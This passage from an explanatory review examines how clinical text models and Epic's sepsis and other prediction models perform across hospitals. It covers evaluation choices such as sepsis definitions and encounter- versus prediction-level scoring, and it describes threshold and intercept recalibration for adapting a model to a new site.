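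Agreement on the same two tasks was nearly as high at Michigan (0.89 and 0.87) as at Pennsylvania (0.90 and 0.88). These figures may be too high because one researcher judged the models' answers after seeing them, rather than marking the notes first. The team also had to change how its software located the relevant part of each note, because many Michigan notes lacked the headings it looked for. Even then, 15% of the selected passages were missing some of the information. A better language model would not have fixed this, because the software selected the passages before the model read them.

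Text models can remain accurate at other hospitals in the same health system. *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry* (2024) describes a BERT model that identifies which heart operations a patient had. The developers trained it at a health system's main campus, ran it unchanged at satellite hospitals, and found no significant difference in AUROC or F1. The satellites did far more bypass operations and far fewer valve repairs, and some of their surgeons worked only there. But this was an easier test than the move from Pennsylvania to Michigan, because the hospitals belonged to one system and operation reports use a fairly standard vocabulary.

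### Predicting readmission from notes

Prediction from notes became much more prominent in 2023 with NYUTron, a model from a New York health system. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* describes pretraining the model on the system's notes and fine-tuning it for five tasks: predicting readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, a comorbidity score, and whether an insurer would refuse to pay. AUROC ranged from 0.787 to 0.949, 5% to 15% better than traditional models. The developers suggested that fine-tuning could help the model work at other sites.

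Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in *Generalization in Healthcare AI* with ClinicLLM, which starts from NYUTron's pretrained weights. NYUTron was pretrained on 7.2 million notes about 387,144 patients, written between 2011 and 2020 at four hospitals in the system. The team fine-tuned ClinicLLM to predict readmission within 30 days, using about 162,000 notes that doctors wrote at admission at the same hospitals.

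All four hospitals were in the training data, so this test shows how evenly one model performs across the hospitals it was trained on, and is not a full external test. The model could perform worse at a hospital outside the system than at any of these four.

The overall AUROC was 0.769 on a random test set and 0.736 on new patients from the second half of 2021. The overall figure for the later patients conceals large differences between the hospitals:

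| Hospital | Notes used for fine-tuning | Readmission rate | AUROC, shared model | AUROC, fine-tuned on own notes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 14.8% | 0.746 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 13.7% | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 9.7% | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 14.4% | 0.512 | 0.572 |

The shared model did no better than guessing at Hospital 4. Its AUROC there had been 0.709 on the random test, so a hospital relying on that test would have expected a moderately useful model.

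The random test was probably too easy. The pretraining notes covered most of the same years as the random test set, so the model had probably already been trained on other notes about many of the test patients, and some of those notes could have described the readmission it was supposed to predict. Rahman and colleagues' measurements of perplexity fit this explanation. Perplexity measures how poorly a model guesses hidden words, where 1 means it always guesses correctly. The median was between 2.1 and 2.4 at each hospital in the random test and about 3.0 for the later patients. The researchers attribute the rise to patients whose information was absent from pretraining. Splitting the fine-tuning notes by patient would not remove this leakage, because the model was already trained on notes about those patients during pretraining.

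Perplexity for the later patients was almost the same at all four hospitals, from 2.97 to 3.07, so unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the failure at Hospital 4. A shortage of training notes can't be the whole explanation either, since Hospital 3 had only about a thousand more and reached 0.699. When the team trained on equal numbers of notes from Hospitals 1 and 2, Hospital 1 still did better. The remaining possible causes are differences in patients, in practice or in how each hospital records readmissions, and the study doesn't show which of them mattered.

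AUROC clearly depended in part on the patients. Among the later patients, it was 0.808 for those aged 18 to 35 but 0.648 for those over 60, and 0.748 for those with few other illnesses but 0.581 for those with the most. The case-mix effect described earlier probably explains part of this, so a hospital with older and sicker patients should expect a lower AUROC from such a model.

Fine-tuning on Hospital 4's own notes raised its AUROC from 0.512 to 0.572. Rahman and colleagues report this as an 11.74% improvement, but that is a relative gain. The absolute gain is 0.06, and the model is still only slightly better than random guessing. The gain may also be partly due to chance. If Hospital 4 supplied the same share of the later notes as of the training notes, its test set had about 440 notes and 60 readmissions, and the 95% confidence interval around each AUROC would extend about 0.08 either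 way. The fall from 0.709 is too large to attribute to chance.

Two other remedies did worse. For the two small hospitals, the team added similar notes from the larger ones. At Hospital 4, this raised AUROC on the random test from 0.709 to 0.748 but lowered it on the later patients from 0.512 to 0.500, so a team with only the random test would have chosen this remedy and made its predictions slightly worse. Grouping similar notes across all the hospitals and fine-tuning a model for each group also lowered accuracy at three of the four.

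Calibration was poor throughout. Rahman and colleagues report an expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, of 0.21 at Hospital 1 and 0.42 at Hospital 4. At Hospital 1, 14.8% of patients were readmitted. A model can't underestimate a 14.8% risk by 21 percentage points, so most of the predicted risks there must have been far too high. Fine-tuning on local notes reduced the error to 0.12 at Hospital 1, 0.08 at Hospital 3 and 0.22 at Hospital 4, but it stayed at 0.22 at Hospital 2. For the small hospitals, the improvement in calibration was a bigger benefit than the change in AUROC.

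Models that read clinical notes can still be more accurate than models that use only coded data. *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes* (2023) compared methods at Boston Children's Hospital. The best model that used only coded data had an AUROC of 0.725, and a language model that read the notes reached 0.846. Further pretraining on the hospital's own notes, from patients outside the study, raised this to 0.897. These results come from one hospital, and a model that gains accuracy by learning that hospital's writing may lose more accuracy at a new one.

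There is little direct evidence that clinical text models lose accuracy at new hospitals. Khambete and colleagues cite a study predicting intensive-care patients' outcomes, in which a model from one academic medical centre did better at another academic centre than at a community hospital.

### Large language models without local training

Most results so far come from models trained for one task on labelled notes. Since about 2023, teams have also used general-purpose large language models, which follow written instructions and need no labelled examples. Because these models have not learned one hospital's habits from its labelled notes, their accuracy might fall less at a new hospital.

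Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Pennsylvania epilepsy notes in *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*. They compared the fine-tuned BERT model with Llama 2, an open model from Meta that received only instructions.

| Author of the note | Fine-tuned BERT, accuracy | Llama 2, accuracy | Notes with the most common answer |
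|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy specialist | 84% | 74% | 62% |
| Other neurologist | 67% | 76% | 47% |
| Doctor outside neurology | 52% | 49% | 35% |

BERT was better on specialists' notes, the kind it had trained on, and Llama 2 was better on other neurologists' notes. Even on specialists' notes, BERT needed 420 labelled notes before it clearly beat Llama 2. Neither did well outside neurology, where the small difference between them could be chance. Llama 2's accuracy on specialists' notes ranged from 50% to 74% across four wordings of its instructions. A hospital using such a model would therefore still need some labelled notes to test them.

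An untuned model can also help explain why accuracy falls at a new hospital. It hasn't learned the first hospital's style from labelled examples, so if its accuracy falls, the new notes are probably harder or contain a different mix of answers. If only a tuned model's accuracy falls, that model had probably learned patterns specific to the first hospital.

*Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four medical language models, including ClinicalBERT and GatorTron, on public datasets of medical notes, then tested them on notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital network. For finding medical concepts, the models' F1 was at least 15% lower than on the public data, and for answering questions about the notes, their scores were at least 35% lower. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, scored 3% to 17% higher on the Pakistani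 notes than on the public ones without any tuning. This suggests that the Pakistani notes were not harder in themselves and that the medical models had been fitted too closely to the public data.

Fine-tuning the medical models on local notes raised F1 by 7.5% to 15%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the hospital labelled only 200 notes and a fifth of them served as the test set, but the contrast between the two kinds of model is large enough to be informative.

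*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* (2026) found the opposite pattern. A model trained to sort patients' online questions into eight types at one hospital's messaging service fell from an F1 of 0.680 to 0.582 on a national website. Two untuned language models fell by about 0.20, to 0.39. By the yardstick above, the website's questions were harder or had a different mix of types, and the trained model handled them better. Both language models scored lower than the trained one even at the first site, and the only one whose size is reported is small by current standards. Patients' questions also differ from doctors' notes, so the result is a warning that untuned models can fail badly in a new setting, but weak evidence of how well they read hospital records.

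*Hazard-aware adaptations bridge the generalization gap in large language models* (2025) is the largest study of the question. It tested a model on five tasks about smoking history, using notes from more than 100 Veterans Affairs sites across the United States and the public Boston notes. The researchers rewrote the model's instructions to prevent the errors they found, which helped it work at both institutions. Macro-F1 was then 0.86 on the veterans' notes and 0.85 on the Boston notes.

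Although the scores were similar, the errors differed. The team reviewed 2,955 notes and outputs, recording the type of each error and how often the feature that caused it appeared at each institution. Some errors were more common at one institution because the feature was more common there. For example, the veterans' notes contained more text from templates, which caused errors at both institutions. Other errors were more common at the institution whose data the team had not used to adapt the system, although the feature that caused them was equally common at both. These occurred when the task required something that conflicted with the model's usual behaviour. Only this second kind of error is a failure to generalise, and an overall F1 score does not distinguish it from the first.

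The researchers also applied the system to lung cancer screening, where eligibility depends on smoking history. Among veterans who later developed lung cancer, it identified 59% as eligible, compared with 8% for the national tools in use at the time. Even an imperfect model can be a large improvement on a coded field that staff rarely fill in.

Fine-tuned large language models also seem to lose less accuracy than the older models did. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* (2026), researchers in Bern fine-tuned a Mistral model to identify other illnesses in the records of patients with sleep disorders. When they ran it unchanged on 250 discharge summaries from Boston, macro-F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The researchers suspect that the model had learned a pattern from the Bern records, where doctors often list a stroke patient's other illnesses together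 in a section on risk factors. The loss of 0.04 is small for a move to another continent and a different kind of patient. It is less than half the loss of the 2019 model that removed names from notes, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

### Do newer models close the gap?

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, November 2026) is the widest comparison. It gave 46 language models the same instructions and asked whether each of 380 notes showed that the patient had any of 29 conditions. The US National Institutes of Health supplied 180 admission notes, and the other 200 were discharge notes from Boston. The best models reached an F1 of about 0.72 (Llama 3.3 scored 0.725 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.722), while GPT-4 scored 0.703.

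Models with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of errors. When GPT-4 reported a condition, it was right 83% of the time, but it missed 39% of the conditions. Llama 3.3 missed only 24%, but was right 70% of the time. Which is better depends on how the hospital uses the answers. A team choosing patients for a drug trial can check each candidate by hand, so it would prefer Llama 3.3. A system that adds diagnoses to the record automatically would need GPT-4 or a model better than either.

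These scores combine both hospitals, so they don't show how much a model's accuracy differs between them. A comparison would also be hard to interpret, because a medical student labelled one hospital's notes and a radiology resident labelled the other's. They recorded anaemia from blood loss in 1 of the 180 admission notes and 53 of the 200 discharge notes, a difference that could come from the patients, the type of note or the reader. To measure how well a model transfers, the same people would have to label notes of the same type from both hospitals.

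Among the open models, larger and more recent versions did better, mainly because their precision improved. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.634 and the 70-billion version 0.712, but the 405-billion version scored almost no higher than that. All 46 models date from early 2025 or before, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. These newer models would probably make fewer mistakes with abbreviations, negation and unfamiliar headings, which caused many of the older systems' errors.

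Even a more capable model can extract the right answer from the wrong evidence. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that language models extracting patients' drug use from the Boston notes may rely on superficial cues. A model might, for example, infer drug use from a nearby mention of smoking or alcohol. This could work well at a hospital whose template separates the three subjects but badly at one whose template puts them on the same line.

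The gap between hospitals has narrowed for extraction. Pennsylvania's fine-tuned BERT lost 12 points in Michigan in 2023, while the 2025 and 2026 studies of large language models on hospital notes found losses of 4 points or fewer in Boston, Bern and the veterans' hospitals. But each of these later comparisons used notes from a single Boston hospital on one side, so the evidence comes from very few places. None of the studies covers the newest models. The remaining errors follow local templates and conventions that a hospital can find only by checking a sample of its own notes.

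There is much less reason to expect the same improvement in prediction. The four New York hospitals' notes were about equally easy for ClinicLLM to process, yet its predictions still failed at one of them. Even a model that interpreted every sentence correctly would lack any information left out of the notes, which might include that one hospital discharges patients earlier than another or that its patients have nobody at home to look after them. The studies of general-purpose models here tested what information the models can find in a note, but none tested whether their predictions of readmission or death remain accurate from one hospital to the next.

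## One vendor's models in many hospitals: the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells record software to hospitals and had 41% of the US inpatient market in 2025 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). The company also builds prediction models from the records of a few customers and offers them to the rest. Its sepsis model has therefore run at hundreds of hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Outside researchers have tested two versions, and their results differ partly because the hospitals differ and partly because the researchers scored the model differently.

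### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic released the first version in 2018. It is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. Michigan's alerts went off at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 843 of them with sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12%. Antibiotics were late in only 183 of those 843 cases, the group that an early warning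 could help most.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would probably have raised the PPV, but it could not have raised the sensitivity above 33% or changed the AUROC.

### When does sepsis begin?

The larger disagreement was over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of the US health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

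Other evidence suggests that the definition of sepsis matters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and measured an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, the top of Epic's range.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the model's measured accuracy depends on the timing of the scores counted. They assigned each of 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations its highest eligible score from the model, and changed only which scores were eligible.

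| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Version 1 uses antibiotics as a predictor, so its score can rise because a doctor has already acted, which is the kind of leakage described earlier.

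Part of the fall occurs because less information is available earlier in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so leakage probably explains less than half of the loss between the second and third rows.

Using each patient's highest score may also have made the model look worse, because longer stays give more chances of a high score, as in the Berlin study. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay of the other patients was 86 hours. The figure of 0.62 may therefore understate how well version 1 ranks patients, although its alerts would still have gone off for those patients without sepsis.

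In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic replied that several organisations had studied the same model in other workflows and published on its benefits for patients. Such benefits are possible even if the model ranks patients poorly by risk, because an alert can prompt staff to look at a patient again.

### Nine hospitals and two emergency departments

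Michigan might have been unusual. Researchers then tested version 1 at nine hospitals in one US network, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's results from those researchers.

| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
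| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The model scored below Epic's range at every hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common, where more patients had several illnesses and where more had cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

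The table supports this mainly because of hospitals A and B, which had the most sepsis and together supplied 41% of the encounters. The other seven show no steady trend: hospital E had twice as much sepsis as hospital C but nearly the same AUROC. With only nine hospitals, and with sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses likely to occur together, we can't tell which of these traits lowered the AUROC.

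A low rate of sepsis doesn't guarantee useful alerts either. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 of the model in two county emergency departments in Houston, where 5,433 of 145,885 visits (3.7%) involved sepsis. Only 550 of those patients (10%) had an alert in the six hours before sepsis began. The paper gives a sensitivity of 14.7% because it leaves out patients whose alerts came at other times. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero.

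### Version 2 and local training

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and Epic trained it on Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Sepsis-3 is a research definition based on suspected infection and a rise in the SOFA score. The main change for hospitals is that each can retrain the model on its own past patients. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for retraining.

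*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained the model. The researchers collected the scores as the model ran in daily care. For each system, they found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases and calculated the other measures at that cutoff.

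| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis, before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
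| Median warning before sepsis, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1. The hospitals kept version 1 running in the background, and on the same patients its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 0.07 to 0.14. Comparing the two versions on the same patients is much fairer than comparing version 2 with the AUROC of 0.63 from 2021, because the new study also includes emergency patients who went home, which tends to raise AUROC. We can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from local training, because Epic also changed the algorithm and the outcome label.

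The thresholds varied more than the AUROCs. Emory's threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases there but would have caught fewer at Michigan, and Michigan's threshold of 14 would have produced many more alerts at Emory. The score is not a percentage risk. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 in Boston and found that treating the score as a percentage risk gave an average error of five percentage points, though only 2.9% of patients developed sepsis. Each hospital therefore has to find its own threshold, even when the vendor, the software and the training procedure are the same.

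The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients with sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, a routine test that includes white blood cells, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed nearly a third of all cases, so the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total. At the other three systems it caught 48% to 54% of the total. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that no alert was needed, but a hospital that is slow to process blood tests will have more patients whom the model can't help.

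The four health systems each trained the model on their own patients, so they ran four different models that shared the same inputs and algorithm. Each model was then tested on later patients from the same system. This is local validation repeated at four places, and it doesn't show how well Emory's model would work in Cleveland. The results are useful evidence for a hospital that plans to train its own model the same way, but weak evidence for one that can't retrain the model.

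The study's alerts were live, so they may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the Sepsis-3 label requires, which would make correct predictions look more common. This effect was probably small, because the researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, and the hospitals had already been using version 1 alerts. AUROC was highest at hospitals where most sepsis began in the emergency department, such as Emory (72% of cases) and MetroHealth (60%). Sepsis that develops later in a stay is harder to predict.

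Warning time matters as much as accuracy, and a few hours may not be enough. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers gave 153 clinicians written summaries of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a summary than on a busy ward, but Emory's median warning of 1.9 hours would still often come after a doctor had reason to act.

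### The same scores under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of the model at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in and around Boston. They trained it on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023 and ran it silently on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024, so no alert could influence treatment. They scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis that US hospitals and researchers use.

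| Definition | Main use | Share with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The 0.09 spread between definitions at one health system is nearly as wide as the 0.10 spread among the four systems in the February study.

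The model was trained on Sepsis-3 but did best on SEP-1. One likely reason is timing, since AUROC was higher for definitions that place the onset later, which give the model more information beforehand. SEP-1 also relies on abnormal vital signs and laboratory results, which are among the model's inputs. Alerts were nonetheless most useful for Sepsis-3, which had the most cases. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, PPV was 11.4% for Sepsis-3, 6.8% for SEP-1 and 5.9% for the Adult Sepsis Event.

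Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test of whether the model identifies sepsis before doctors suspect it. For Sepsis-3, AUROC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. In the lactate analysis, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes PPV across all levels of sensitivity, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. If the model had simply lost information, both measures would have fallen. The restriction more likely left a group in which sepsis was more common, perhaps mainly patients whose doctors had ordered a lactate test, who all looked ill and were hard to rank. The 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that version 2 depends on doctors' suspicions, but a reasonable estimate of how well it ranks patients whose doctors are already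 concerned.

Of all the encounters, 68% were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. For predicting which patients on a ward will develop sepsis, the AUROC is likely to be closer to 0.75.

### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

Most of the AUROCs above are encounter-level results, like the peak-score results in the Berlin study. Prediction-level evaluation, like that study's continuous evaluation, counts every score, and a high score is correct only if sepsis follows within a set time, such as four hours.

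Suppose a model makes one prediction an hour for two patients. The first develops sepsis at hour 30 and is above the threshold from hour 20 to hour 29. The second never develops sepsis but is above the threshold for 30 hours. At the encounter level, the model flags two patients and one develops sepsis, so PPV is 50%. At the prediction level with a four-hour limit, a flag is correct only if sepsis begins within four hours. The four predictions from hour 26 to hour 29 are correct, the other six for the first patient are too early, and all 30 for the second are wrong, so PPV is 4 out of 40, or 10%.

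The February study reported results at both the encounter level and the prediction level. At the prediction level with a four-hour limit, PPV was 0.02–0.04, compared with 0.13–0.26 at the encounter level, and AUROC was 0.75–0.86, compared with 0.82–0.92. Sensitivity fell from 60% to 25–44%, because one high score is enough to catch a patient at the encounter level, while at the prediction level every score shortly before sepsis has to be high.

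Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a much wider gap. They ran version 2 silently, without retraining it, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. Unlike the February and April studies, theirs was an external test of one fixed model. AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. At a threshold of 25, which Epic suggests as a starting point, there were about 6 false alerts for each true one when counted per patient and 24 when counted per prediction.

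Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients with sepsis, the method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which nobody could identify without knowing when sepsis would begin, and it discarded earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, so they had few chances to get a high score. In the Michigan inpatient data, by contrast, patients without sepsis had long stays, which lowered version 1's AUROC. The same scoring method can therefore raise or lower an AUROC depending on which patients a study includes.

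Their per-prediction figure is also well below the others, which ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 for limits of 4 to 12 hours. Local training may explain some of the difference, but so may the method. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, starting at the second, and averaged them. The more usual method, pooling all predictions, raises a model's AUROC if it gives higher scores soon after arrival, when staff already know sepsis is more likely. No study has compared the retrained and original versions on the same patients, so the benefit of local training has not been measured.

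The method a hospital should use depends on what staff do with the score. If a high score puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the encounter-level result is the relevant one, and in the February study staff would review four to eight alerts per case. If each alert interrupts a nurse who must decide whether to act now, the prediction-level result matters more, and staff would review 21 to 35 alerts per case with a 12-hour limit.

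Hospitals usually silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate. At the Boston-area hospitals, an eight-hour silence lowered the per-prediction AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence the alert due just before sepsis began.

### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of Epic's models, published up to August 2025 and covering more than 2.3 million patients.

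| Model | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Range of results | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (transfer to intensive care or death) | 7 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 |

For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models, the pooled confidence interval lay below Epic's reported range. The readmission shortfall deserves less weight because the pool includes one study of patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home, where the AUROC was 0.51, and another of cancer patients. At three Duke hospitals with ordinary inpatients, the same model scored 0.72 to 0.76, about what Epic reported. The end-of-life model did worst on patients with cancer, who are more alike in their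 risk of dying, but even among 215,731 older adults it reached only 0.82, well short of Epic's 0.89.

The sepsis model's shortfall in accuracy is large, but the evidence comes from few places. Nine of the 11 results come from one hospital network. The other two come from Michigan and cover some of the same months, so many of the same patients probably appear in both. The results also vary so much that their average is a poor guide to the model's accuracy at a new hospital. Applying the earlier prediction-interval formula to the 11 AUROCs gives a range of about 0.50 to 0.80.

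The Deterioration Index came closest to Epic's figure. A hospital can still benefit from a model with an AUROC of 0.79 if it responds well to the alerts. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports 18% lower mortality in a New Jersey health system that sent the alerts straight to an emergency team. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the team was also called out more often. The mortality result covers the alerts and the response together, so it can't show how much the model's accuracy contributed.

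In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded to the meta-analysis by saying that the studies mostly covered first-generation models, that the current sepsis model allows local training, and that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems. The first point is correct, since every sepsis result in the meta-analysis is for version 1. The validation showed an improvement, but PPV still differed twofold between the four systems. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using version 1.

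## Adapting a model to a new hospital

A hospital that finds a model inaccurate on its own patients can adjust it instead of discarding it. The smallest adjustment, moving the alert threshold, requires data from a few dozen local patients who had the outcome, while building a new model can require data from many thousands of patients. Binuya and colleagues found agreement among guidance papers that researchers should adjust a reasonable model before building another. Researchers often build new models instead; for example, around 60 exist for breast cancer prognosis, and most use the same predictors.

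### Choosing a new threshold

The hospital can change the score that triggers an alert without changing the model. To catch 85% of cases, it finds the score that 85% of its own past patients with the outcome reached. This doesn't require the model's weights, and AUROC stays the same because no patient's score changes. The threshold is less reliable when it is based on few cases. With 30 cases, the true sensitivity could be 13 percentage points higher or lower than 85%.

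Changing the threshold doesn't correct the predicted risks. Doctors who have agreed to act at a 10% risk need that figure to be accurate, so the hospital has to correct the predictions.

### Correcting the intercept

Predicted risks are often too high at a hospital where the outcome is rarer. As shown earlier, a patient's odds of the outcome are the hospital's overall odds multiplied by a ratio, which compares how common the patient's findings are among people with and without the outcome. If only the share of patients with the outcome, π, differs between the two hospitals, the correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, k:

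$$k = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}, \qquad p' = \frac{kp}{1-p+kp}$$

If a model moves from a hospital where 10% of patients have the outcome to one where 5% do, the odds of the outcome fall from 0.111 to 0.053, a ratio k of 0.474. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which are multiplied by k to give 0.118, or a risk of about 10.6%. A prediction of 50% becomes 32%, so the correction doesn't simply halve each risk. In a logistic regression, it adds ln(0.474), or −0.75, to the intercept β₀.

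Multiplying every patient's odds by the same positive number keeps the patients in the same order, so AUROC does not change. The hospital could flag the same patients by keeping the old predictions and raising its threshold from 10% to 19%, but doctors would see risks that are too high.

The formula assumes that patients with the outcome have the same mix of characteristics at both hospitals, and that patients without it do too. This assumption suits diagnosis better than prognosis (see the section on case mix). If the outcome is rarer at the second hospital because its patients are younger, a model that uses age already predicts lower risks for them, and the correction would count the age difference twice. The hospital can check by running the unchanged model on its own patients. If the average prediction already matches the hospital's outcome rate of 5%, the intercept needs no correction.

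It is safer to estimate the correction from local outcomes, which requires no assumption about why the rates differ:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + LP$$

The hospital chooses *a* so that the predicted number of events equals the observed number. With 100 local cases of a rare outcome, the hospital can estimate the ratio of observed to predicted events to within about 20%.

### Correcting the slope, refitting and fine-tuning

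Correcting the intercept can't help when predictions are too extreme but right on average. Logistic recalibration therefore estimates a second number, *b*, which is the calibration slope:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b \times LP$$

In the first section's example, a model predicted a risk of 5% for one group and 45% for another, but 10% of the first group and 40% of the second had the outcome. Setting *a* to −0.27 and *b* to 0.65 corrects both predictions. Patients stay in the same order of risk as long as *b* is positive, so AUROC is again unchanged. Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with a series of steps that can only go up. It can correct more complicated errors but needs more data.

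Refitting, which statisticians also call revision, re-estimates the weights of individual predictors, so it can change how the model ranks patients by risk. For the heart-attack model with eight predictors, a full refit estimates nine numbers instead of one or two. Refitting suits hospitals where the predictors' effects differ from those in the original data, perhaps because staff measure the predictors differently. It needs more patients, and teams often shrink the new weights to limit overfitting. Binuya and colleagues describe a closed testing procedure for choosing the most conservative update that significantly improves the fit.

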